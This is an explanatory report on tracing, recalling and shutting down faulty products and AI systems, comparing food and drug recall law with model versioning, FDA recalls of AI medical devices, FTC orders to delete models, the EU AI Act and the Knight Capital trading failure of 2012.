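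The phase-in ran past the Act's deadline of 27 November 2023 for exchanging data on individual packs. The FDA first held off enforcement for a year and then exempted firms that were already setting up connections with their trading partners. Those exemptions ended in May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers and November 2025 for larger pharmacies. The exemption for small pharmacies, those with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians, was set to run until 27 November 2026, thirteen years after the Act became law.

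The trail also ends at the pharmacy. American pharmacists often count tablets out of a large bottle into a plain vial, and the serial number stays on the bottle.

### Why smaller lots mean smaller recalls

A hypothetical example shows how much the precision of a lot code matters. A salad packer runs two lines for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and each line fills 1,500 bags an hour. On Tuesday, contaminated lettuce runs through line 2 from 10:10 to 10:40 and gets into 750 bags.

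| What the packer can identify | Bags to recall | Share contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| The week only | 240,000 | 0.3% |
| The day | 48,000 | 1.6% |
| The day and the line | 24,000 | 3.1% |
| The day, the line and the hour | 1,500 | 50% |

The scheme in the last row cuts the recall to 1/160 of that in the first, but the packer has to print 32 codes a day and every warehouse has to keep them apart. The reduction also depends on cleaning. If residue stays on the belt until the line closes at 22:00, every bag from 10:00 onward is suspect, and hourly codes reduce the recall only from 24,000 bags to 18,000.

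Similar arithmetic applies to a lender. Suppose it handles 2,000 applications a day and tries a new model version on a random tenth of them for 15 working days. The new version mishandles applications that leave the employer field blank, as 4% do. If the lender recorded the model version with each decision, it can find the 120 affected applications among the 3,000 that the new version scored. If it knows only the trial dates, it has to consider 1,200 blank-field applications out of 30,000, although the old version handled nine tenths of those 1,200 properly. If it knows only that the trial took place sometime in a quarter of 60 working days, it has to consider 4,800.

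Unlike the packer, the lender may be able to recover the missing labels. If it kept the applications, the scores and a copy of both versions, it can run the 1,200 unlabeled applications through each version and see which one reproduces the stored score. This works wherever the two versions give different scores. The lender also loses little by including too many people. It can score 1,080 unaffected people again in seconds, while a packer that recalls 1,080 good bags has to throw them away. This advantage disappears when a person has to redo the work, as when a hospital asks radiologists to read thousands of scans again.

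To work backward from a faulty version, the lender needs a lineage record, the counterpart of the processor's list of six farm codes. It shows which earlier version or outside model the faulty version started from, and which data, code and settings went into it. Annex IV of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document much of this, including where the training data came from and how a version relates to earlier ones.

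### A model retrained every week

A lender that retrains its model every week can still trace its decisions. This produces about 52 versions a year, and if the lender numbers and stores each one, it can match every applicant to a version. Tracing becomes difficult when no single version is at fault.

The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) warns trading firms that a series of small recalibrations, if nobody checks them, can add up to a material change in a model's output that the firm has never tested. The briefing is not binding and covers trading, but small changes can add up in the same way in lending. Suppose a lender's policy requires full testing whenever the approval rate for any group moves more than 2 percentage points from the previous version. Weekly retraining lowers the rate for self-employed applicants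 by 0.3 points each time. No single change is large enough to trigger a test, but after half a year the rate has fallen by 7.8 points.

The lender can close this gap by comparing each version with the last one that passed full testing. On the same figures, the cumulative fall reaches 2.1 points in the seventh week and triggers a test. The lender can also find the people affected by running every later refusal through the tested version and looking at those it would have approved. Some of those refusals will be right, because retraining is supposed to correct old mistakes, so a person still has to judge them.

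ESMA reminds firms that they must timestamp, approve and record every material change, and it recommends that they consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component. It also addresses what counts as one trading strategy, a question similar to the choice of lot size. Some firms group many instruments and venues into a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands, and both practices make it hard for supervisors to link disorderly trading to the strategy that caused it. ESMA says a strategy must pursue a defined objective, produce observable trading behaviour, and be distinguishable enough to test. A lender could apply the same standard by giving its model a new version number whenever a change could alter who gets a loan, even if the developers consider the change minor.

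### One vendor's model in fifty hospitals

Suppose a vendor sells fifty hospitals a model that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Some only change the alarm threshold, while others retrain part of the model on their own scans. If each hospital makes one change every quarter, the product will have 200 local versions after a year.

Now the vendor discovers that the original model misreads images from one make of scanner. It can use one-step records to warn all fifty customers. Those records don't show which hospitals still have the fault, because local retraining may have removed it or made it worse, so each hospital has to test its own version. If the fault came from one hospital's retraining, the other 49 are probably safe, but they can confirm this only if that hospital recorded what it changed.

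The food rule's treatment of transformation fits this case well. Each hospital would give its adjusted model a new identifier and record the vendor's version beside it. Most of the food industry's cost objections are weak here, since adding an identifier to a log costs almost nothing and there are no pallets to keep apart. Software labels can also be checked in a way that food labels cannot, because a developer can compute a hash, a short code that in practice changes if anything in the model file changes. The hospital can then compute the hash again to confirm that it is running the right version. The hash does not cover an alarm threshold stored in a separate settings file, so the hospital has to record that too.

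The FDA's worry about broken chains applies fully to models. An inquiry into a missed stroke starts at the hospital, and it stalls there if the vendor never passed on a version number. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, its version can change overnight under the same product name. ESMA holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys and expects the contract to give the firm access to test documents and records. A hospital would need at least the same access, along with notice of each new version. If the hospital retrains the model and the change amounts to a substantial modification, the AI Act treats the hospital as the provider, with a provider's duties.

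### Training data that nobody can take out again

The analogy is hardest to apply when the fault is in the training data, the equivalent of a bad ingredient. Suppose a credit bureau tells a lender that 40,000 of the records it supplied were wrong. If the lender had included them in a training set of 2 million, 2% of the set is wrong. With a good lineage record, the lender can find within minutes that model versions 5 to 8 were trained on those records, then use the decision log to list everyone those versions scored.

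The lender cannot remove the 40,000 records from version 8. Training adjusts the model's numbers in response to all the records together, so no separate part of the model corresponds to the bad ones. Food firms have the same problem with minced beef. They can trace every packet that contains meat from a sick animal, but they cannot separate that meat from the rest, so they recall the whole packet. The lender likewise has to retire the whole version and train a new one on the remaining 1.96 million records.

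Unlike a butcher, the lender can then measure how much the bad ingredient mattered. Suppose version 8 scored 100,000 people and refused 300 whom the clean model would have approved. The lender should not attribute all 300 refusals to the bureau's file, because training usually involves some randomness, and two models trained on identical data can disagree about borderline applicants. If retraining on the original data also reverses about 200 refusals, the bad records explain perhaps 100. The lender cannot say with confidence which 100, so it would have to review all 300.

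Retraining a conventional credit model may take hours, but retraining a large language model can cost many millions of dollars. Developers can limit the cost by dividing the data into, for example, twenty parts, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs. To remove data, they retrain only the models that used it. This doesn't save money if the 40,000 bad records are scattered across all twenty parts. Dividing the data by supplier would keep them together, much as a packer can keep each farm's lettuce on a separate run. However, each model would then learn from less varied data, and the combined result may be less accurate.

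A bank that builds its system on a rented language model has fewer options. Vendors rarely disclose their training data in enough detail for a customer to check whether a particular file was in it, so the bank learns little more than the vendor's name when it traces one step back.

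## Recall: withdrawing a product, a device or a decision

Once a firm has found the units affected by a fault, it has to correct them even though other people now have them. Food and drug regulators have an established procedure for this, which makers of AI medical devices already follow. A bank that has wrongly refused loans has a similar task but no such procedure to follow.

### What counts as a recall

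The FDA's definition of a recall (21 CFR 7.3) covers only violations over which the agency would otherwise take legal action, such as seizing the product. The firm may remove the product or correct it where it is, which includes repairing, modifying, relabelling or inspecting it. A technician who repairs an infusion pump at the bedside may therefore be carrying out a recall, as may a vendor that changes its software over the internet.

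Three other actions resemble a recall. The table illustrates all four with the tracing example, in which a vendor's stroke-detection model misreads images from one make of scanner.

| Action | Meaning | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by correction | Putting a seriously unlawful product right where it is | Send every hospital a patch for the scanner fault |
| Market withdrawal | Removing or correcting a product over a minor violation or none | Retire an old version on its normal schedule |
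| Stock recovery | Removing or correcting a product that has not left the firm's control | Find the fault before any hospital has installed the version |
| Safety notice | Telling users about a fault and what to do about it | Ask radiologists to read scans from that scanner without the software |

European device law requires manufacturers to send such messages, known as field safety notices, when they take corrective action. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that the notices cover anything from labelling errors to malfunctioning algorithms. A notice by itself does not change the product. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where relabelling counts as a correction, so a letter that changes the instructions for use can be part of a recall.

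Firms have an obvious reason to prefer milder terms than "recall." FDA's guidance document *Product Recalls, Including Removals and Corrections* (2020) tells them not to write "market withdrawal" or "stock recovery" on a recall letter.

### From the first complaint to the end of the recall

A recall usually starts with complaints, the firm's own tests or an inspection. According to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a device maker that corrects or removes a product to reduce a health risk must report this to the agency within 10 working days of starting, even if user error caused the problem. If there is no risk to health, the firm only has to keep a record.

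The FDA then judges the hazard. It considers whether the product has already injured anyone, who is exposed, how serious the harm could be and how likely it is, and gives the recall a class:

- Class I: a reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death
- Class II: possible temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm
- Class III: harm to health is unlikely.

The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) uses the same class numbers for meat, but defines Class II as a remote probability of any harm. Meat that is quite likely to cause a day's stomach ache fits neither Class I nor Class II very well.

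The recall class of a software fault can depend on how people use the software. A missed stroke alert may do little harm if a radiologist promptly reads every scan anyway, but if the hospital uses alerts to decide which scans to read first, a patient could wait for hours while brain tissue dies. A vendor with both kinds of customer would have to plan for the worse case.

Next, the firm and the FDA settle the depth of the recall, which is how far down the supply chain it goes, whether to wholesalers, to shops and pharmacies, or to the people who use the product. The firm can start without waiting for the FDA's view. It writes to its direct customers with the lot or serial numbers, the reason for the recall, the hazard and instructions, and customers who have passed the product on must write to their own customers. The FDA advises against writing to everyone, because many customers already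 receive hundreds of recall notices a year that do not concern them, and they stop paying attention. The agency reserves public warnings for cases where nothing else seems likely to stop people using the product.

An effectiveness check establishes whether customers received the recall notice and acted on it. The FDA has five levels of check, which range from contacting all customers (level A) to contacting 10% (C), 2% (D) or none (E). For the stroke vendor's fifty hospitals, level D would mean contacting only one. A vendor whose software reports its version number could check every installation automatically, so it has little excuse for doing less than level A.

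The firm sends the FDA progress reports, generally every two to four weeks. The FDA terminates the recall when the firm has made all reasonable efforts and it is reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or corrected, even without proof for every unit.

### Who can order a recall

Most American recalls are formally voluntary, and where a regulator can order one, the danger it has to show first varies by product.

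| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Meat, poultry and egg products | No power to order a recall | National authorities can order a recall |
| Most other food | The FDA can order one if the food is probably adulterated or hides a major allergen, and could cause serious harm or death | National authorities can order a recall |
| Ordinary medicines | The FDA can only request one | National authorities must stop supply and have a harmful or defective medicine withdrawn |
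| Controlled substances, such as opioids | The FDA can order one if serious harm or death is reasonably probable | As for ordinary medicines |
| Vaccines, blood products and other biological products | The FDA must order one if a lot is an imminent or substantial hazard | As for ordinary medicines |
| Medical devices | The FDA can order one if serious harm or death is reasonably probable | National authorities can require corrective action, and impose a recall if the firm fails to act |

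Firms have less choice about a "voluntary" recall than the term suggests. A US meat plant must have a written recall plan and must tell FSIS within 24 hours of learning that unsafe or mislabelled product has left the plant. If it refuses to recall the product, FSIS can ask the Department of Justice to have it seized. The EU's general food law directly requires a food company to withdraw a product at once if it has reason to believe the product is unsafe, and to recall it from consumers if nothing less will protect them.

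The FDA can order a device recall only if the fault meets the test for Class I. For a Class II fault, which could include much mildly inaccurate software, it has to persuade the manufacturer to act or go to court. Even for a dangerous device, the FDA first orders the firm to stop distribution and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The firm can then ask for a hearing, and only afterwards can the FDA extend the order to a recall. For software, the first order already achieves most of what a recall would, since there is nothing to collect.

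Some members of Congress want to close the gap for ordinary medicines. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in March, would do little more than replace "controlled substance" with "drug" in the existing law. Public Citizen, a consumer group backing a similar House bill, said most people would be shocked to learn of the gap, RAPS reported. The March bill went to committee, and Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026) does not list it among the FDA bills that had advanced by early August.

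### What recalls of AI medical devices reveal

Two groups have examined whether AI devices that reached the American market with little clinical evidence are recalled more often. Most such devices enter through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to test the product on patients.

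In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the share that other researchers had reported for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

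The 43% overstates the early share of recalls because many of the devices were new, so late recalls had not had time to appear. Lee and colleagues also estimated how long devices go without a first recall, which allows for the shorter follow-up. By that measure, manufacturers recall 3.4% of devices in the first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Recalls do peak early, although the comparison with other devices probably overstates the peak. Lee and colleagues also counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one fault in five related products could count five times.

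Ren and colleagues followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. They took the list and the recall data from Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The raw differences are large:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
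| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Ren and colleagues then built a statistical model of the time to recall that also accounted for device type, regulatory history and problems reported after sale. In it, missing information about clinical studies was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no increase or even a small decrease. Ren and colleagues call the link an increased risk because their test required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a typical device with no reported problems, the model gives a one-year recall risk of 3.7% with a clinical study (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%).

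The model may understate the value of clinical evidence. If poor testing leads to malfunctions and malfunctions lead to recalls, then adjusting for reported malfunctions removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The model could also overstate that value, because Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether the AI was built into a physical machine. Such devices had 4.45 times the recall rate of software on its own (interval 1.92 to 10.66), the clearest result in the study. If they also tend to lack clinical studies, hardware could explain part of the study's 2.8. Some of these recalls may have nothing to do with the AI, since the FDA's list includes whole scanners and even implants.

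Together, the studies make it likely that untested devices are recalled more often, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The studies can't show that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

### Errors that never lead to a recall

A manufacturer can recall a product only after somebody notices a fault. When software misses a stroke, the doctors may never learn that it should have raised an alert. If they do, a single miss looks like the occasional error that any test makes.

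Suppose the stroke model normally catches 90% of strokes, but only 80% on the badly matched scanner. A hospital that scans 20 stroke patients a year on that machine should expect four misses instead of two. A model that still caught 90% would miss four or more in about 13% of years by chance, so the hospital has little reason to complain. Ten such hospitals together would see about 40 misses among 200 patients instead of 20, and a model that caught 90% would almost never miss that many. To find this pattern, somebody has to confirm every stroke, check whether the model flagged it and pool the results across hospitals, which a complaints system does not do.

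Reports collected after sale seem to miss a lot. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22, or about half, had no matching entry in either the FDA's adverse event database or the European safety notices they searched. Some entries may exist under a different product name.

Vendors can also fix faults without issuing a recall. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that were not labelled as recalls, and nobody knows how many of those updates corrected something dangerous. A low recall count may therefore mean that a device is safe, that few hospitals use it, or that its maker doesn't look very hard for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors press such companies to launch quickly. Another possible reason is that these companies sell more units and have larger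 complaints departments.

### Trials before clearance or monitoring after it

Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, senior author of the 2025 study, wants either proper human studies before clearance or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work" (Optometry Times, 2025). MedTech Dive reports a version of this proposal in which the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the maker had no public clinical data or other proof that the device worked in practice.

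More AI medical devices could be tested in trials. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) searched trial registries and medical journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared up to December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay's (2026) summary of the results. Researchers had tested only three for their effect on patients' health, as opposed to the accuracy of their output. An accurate device can still have no effect on patients' health, and no recall system would detect that.

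The case for monitoring is that a trial tests only one version of a product, and only in the hospitals that take part. A trial of the stroke model could easily have missed its fault if none of those hospitals owned the problem scanner, and the results apply less to the product each time the vendor retrains the model. In Ren and colleagues' data, the problems most often reported for recalled devices concerned usage, including use in ways the manufacturer had not expected. Windecker and colleagues call for continued monitoring after approval.

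American law already allows planned changes to a model. Under a 2022 statute, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. According to the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing each one, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The stroke vendor might propose to retrain its model for new scanners and release each retrained version only if it catches at least 90% of strokes on 500 test scans from each scanner type.

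With such a plan, the FDA reviews the test in advance rather than each version. That is sensible as long as the test resembles actual use, but it leaves the vendor to judge its own results. The vendor must still report an update that corrects a fault endangering patients, because the reporting rule has no exemption for planned retraining.

Expiring clearances look like the best of these proposals for software, because they would force manufacturers to gather evidence from ordinary hospitals. But five years is too long, because Lee and colleagues estimate that about two fifths of the first recalls within five years come in the first year. The evidence would also have to cover the version on sale at renewal, or a vendor could renew the clearance of an untested model using evidence from its predecessor.

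### A software fix, an injection and a refused loan

Software can be recalled faster and more completely than food. The stroke vendor can send its patch overnight and see by morning that 47 of the 50 hospitals have installed it. The patch protects future patients but does not help the thousands whose scans the faulty version has already analyzed, some of whom may have had a stroke that nobody treated. The vendor can also ask hospitals to read those scans again. That request is still within the ordinary meaning of a recall, because the FDA's definition of correction includes patient monitoring.

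A recall cannot remove a drug that has already been injected. In 2012 an American pharmacy recalled steroid injections contaminated with fungus after doctors had given them to nearly 14,000 people. The recall protected people who would have received the remaining vials, but health departments had to contact those already injected one by one so that doctors could look for early signs of meningitis.

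The refused loan falls between these cases. The bank can reverse its decision with a phone call, whereas removing an implant takes surgery. But by then the plumber may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate, or turned down work because she had no van, and those consequences are harder to reverse.

A decision also differs from a product because the bank can usually reverse it in only one direction. The faulty model may have approved people it should have refused, but they have signed contracts, and a lender generally can't demand its money back on the grounds that its own software made a mistake. A recall of lending decisions therefore covers, in practice, only refusals and terms that were too harsh.

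### Putting lending decisions right

In 2015 Wells Fargo corrected the original error in its mortgage software but left the decisions that error had affected in place. In 2018 the bank disclosed that calculation errors in the software had led it to deny, or fail to offer, easier repayment terms to about 870 struggling customers who qualified. It had foreclosed on 545 of them. Some families waited three years after the correction to hear that they should have had a chance to keep their homes. The bank then set aside money to compensate them.

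To do this properly, a lender would start with the affected applicants in its decision log and score them again with a corrected model, using the data and the threshold from the day of the original refusal. Otherwise the plumber might be refused again because of the expensive loan she took out after the first refusal. But the lender also has to check that she can afford a loan now. If it should have lent to her then but cannot lend to her today, it owes her compensation instead of a loan.

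Part of the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose a bank wrongly refused an applicant a loan at 8%, and she instead borrowed €10,000 over three years at 14%. Her monthly payment is €342 instead of €313, so she pays about €1,020 more over the life of the loan. Lost work is harder to prove, and many people who were refused gave up and have no receipts.

The third part of the remedy concerns what other companies know about her. An American credit file does not normally show a refusal, but it does show the lender's enquiry, and several enquiries close together can lower a score. If a bank finds that it has sent a credit bureau inaccurate information, American law requires it to send a correction promptly. The GDPR's rule is broader. A company that corrects personal data must tell everyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This is close to the depth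 of a recall, since the correction must reach everyone who received the inaccurate data.

Regulators can make lenders compensate customers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's statute also provides for rewriting contracts. Credit law mostly lacks the routine steps that come before enforcement: a duty to report a faulty model within days, a hazard class, and a check on how many of the affected people the bank reached. A hazard class would be useful because an error that makes someone lose a home needs a faster response than one that delays a phone contract.

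### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has in several cases gone further than asking for a correction and required companies to destroy models. The reason, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, is that a company that deletes only the data still benefits from it through the trained model. The precedent was the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data from Facebook users by deception.

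In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with improperly obtained user data. A year later, under a new name, the company reported that it had done so. Mintz treats the report as proof that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but it is the company's own statement and is weaker evidence than the customer-by-customer check in a drug recall. By January 2024 three more settlements had required the same kind of deletion.

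The FTC's order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, came closest to a product recall. The company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. It also required the company to direct third parties to delete theirs, which gave the order what the food regulator calls depth, meaning how far down the distribution chain a recall extends.

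Supporters of deletion tend to overlook that an order meant to protect people may destroy the evidence they need for a claim. Once the model is gone, nobody can rerun a decision to find out whether it was wrong. A regulator could avoid this by having an independent party keep a sealed copy until all claims are settled. Deletion also leaves past decisions in place, so it does nothing for a shopper whom Rite Aid's staff searched because of a false match.

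The FTC has become less willing to use this remedy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government told the FTC to review past investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation (Holland & Knight, 2026). In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing company, partly on that ground, according to the lawyer Margaret Krawiec. That order did not concern deletion, but in 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Law360 also quotes him as saying that all options remained on the table.

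### Article 20 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 20* sets out the duty to take corrective action. The EU postponed this duty along with the others for high-risk systems. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate the causes at once and notify the market surveillance authorities.

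In the definitions the European Commission reproduces, withdrawal keeps a system still in the supply chain off the market, while recall applies to a system that deployers already have. If a provider does not act, Article 79 lets the authorities order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline.

The duty is broader than American device law because it applies whenever a system fails to comply with the Act, even without a probability of serious harm. It is also vaguer. A vendor could argue that mishandling one blank field does not make a credit model unlawful if its overall accuracy is acceptable. Article 20 has no hazard classes, effectiveness checks or procedure for ending a recall, so authorities will have to decide case by case what "appropriate" means.

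The larger gap for the plumber is that Article 20 does not require anyone to contact the people the system refused or to decide their cases again. The chain of notices ends with the deployer, in this case the bank. If the bank built the model itself, it is both provider and deployer, and would have to notify itself and possibly the regulator.

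## Shutdown: stopping a running system and leaving it safe

A recall can take weeks, and a faulty system keeps producing new cases to correct until someone stops it. A firm must decide who or what triggers the stop, how much to stop, and what state to leave the system in. On Wednesday, the bank in the invented case could rely on a manager who reads complaints, or on a program that suspends the model when refusals jump. It could switch off all scoring, only the new version, or only the scoring of applications with a blank employer field. After that, loan officers might decide by hand, the old version might take over, or applications might pile up. Engineers call the condition in which a stopped system does least harm its safe state, which for some systems is not "off".

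### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One morning in 2012, one of its programs spent 45 minutes making trades that nobody had asked for. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It still contained code named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had a counter that stopped the child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

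In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a scheme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. Knight intended it to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July technicians copied the new code to SMARS's eight servers in stages, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

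The scheme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg.

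Senior staff noticed almost at once that a large position was building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when volume was high. The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that activated it, so the repair spread the fault to them.

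By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. (The SEC's press release gives the 4 million figure for orders, but the settlement order gives it for executions.) Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and paid a $12 million penalty. Within a year its parent company had merged with another trading firm.

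Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives an average loss of about $10.2 million a minute, but Knight did not lose money at a steady rate. The failed repair made the fault worse partway through, and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions after the orders had stopped. Stopping 20 minutes earlier would have saved a great deal, but not necessarily 20 times $10.2 million.

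Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the $6.65 billion of positions had built up evenly, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped SMARS within the first second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped it in about 40 seconds. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because some strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they passed a limit on profit and loss.

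The staff also had no procedure for halting SMARS and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. SMARS normally carried 1% or more of American share trading, so disconnecting it would have cut off customers whose orders were fine. A technician who has to make that decision alone, a few minutes into a fault nobody understands, will probably try to repair the system first.

### Order limits and kill functionality

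Knight broke the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC had already adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). Under the rule, a broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would exceed a pre-set limit on credit or capital, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The agency's staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that these checks must be automatic whenever an electronic system plays any part in executing the trade. The broker chooses its own limits but should be ready to show why it chose them.

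The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive did so in March 2012, though because of a drafting error the certificate said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The reviews behind it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody had asked what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. A bank could make the same mistake with a credit model if it checked that every control on the model's inputs worked but never considered what would happen if the model's output was wrong. The rule is likely to survive in its present form, since a package of SEC proposals from June 2026 would make only conforming changes to it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026).

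European law adds a way to withdraw orders that have already reached the exchange. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, an ability it calls kill functionality. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, information that Knight's staff lacked. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button connected to all its systems, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the exchange can cancel a firm's orders if the firm's own systems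 fail.

Kill functionality alone would have done little for Knight. It cancels orders that are still waiting, whereas Knight's losses came from orders that other traders had already accepted, and SMARS would have gone on sending new ones. Three other articles of RTS 6 fit the case better:

- Article 15 requires a cap on how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When the strategy reaches the cap, the system must shut off automatically and stay off until a designated employee re-enables it.
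- Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of the event that causes them.
- Article 14 requires the firm to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions left behind. The firm must test these arrangements every year.

Article 14 matters most after a system stops. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares when it finally stopped SMARS, and their prices kept moving.

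### Halting a whole market

Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone at once. The SEC's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the American thresholds. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Under a separate mechanism, trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if its price reaches a set distance from its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds.

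A halt based on an index would not have stopped Knight, which was buying some shares and selling others. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, but the market as a whole did not collapse.

South Korea's main share index fell more than 8% on 6 November 2026 and trading stopped for 20 minutes, the tenth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The Korea Exchange's rules for its KOSDAQ market set out what happens both during a halt and when trading resumes. During the first two stages of a halt, traders cannot place new orders but can cancel old ones, so they can withdraw outdated orders before they execute. When trading resumes, the exchange collects orders for ten minutes and sets one opening price for all of them, instead of letting the fastest computer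 trade first.

Korea also has a partial stop, the "sidecar", which suspends only program trading, in which computers place orders for many shares at once. It takes effect when index futures fall at least 5% for a minute. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the exchange used it on 23 November, for the second trading day in a row, suspending program trading for five minutes while people could keep trading.

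A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell 7% on Monday and Thursday of the first week, and the regulator suspended the rule. Lee and Shen (2016) reported in *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* that the regulator's spokesman admitted the harm had outweighed the benefit. Anyone who feared being unable to sell until the next day had a reason to sell before the fall reached 7%. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found this "magnet effect" in a mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In the model, prices become more volatile near the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Their data fit the model's predictions. Researchers disagree about whether the effect explains what happened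 in China.

The magnet effect is not much of a worry in lending, because loan applicants cannot see a bank's threshold and rush to apply before it is reached. A lender has more trouble choosing what to measure. Suppose it receives 2,000 applications a day and normally refuses 39% of them, or 780. The new version wrongly refuses another 30 people a day who left the employer field blank. The daily total has a standard deviation of about 22 from chance alone, so an alarm on total refusals would probably not go off. But among the 80 applicants a day who leave the field blank, refusals would rise from about 31 to 61, nearly seven standard deviations, and an alarm on that group would go off on the first day. The lender would have to think of monitoring that group in advance. Automatic triggers therefore work much better for errors like Knight's, which are large and obvious in the totals, than for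 errors that affect only a few people among many.

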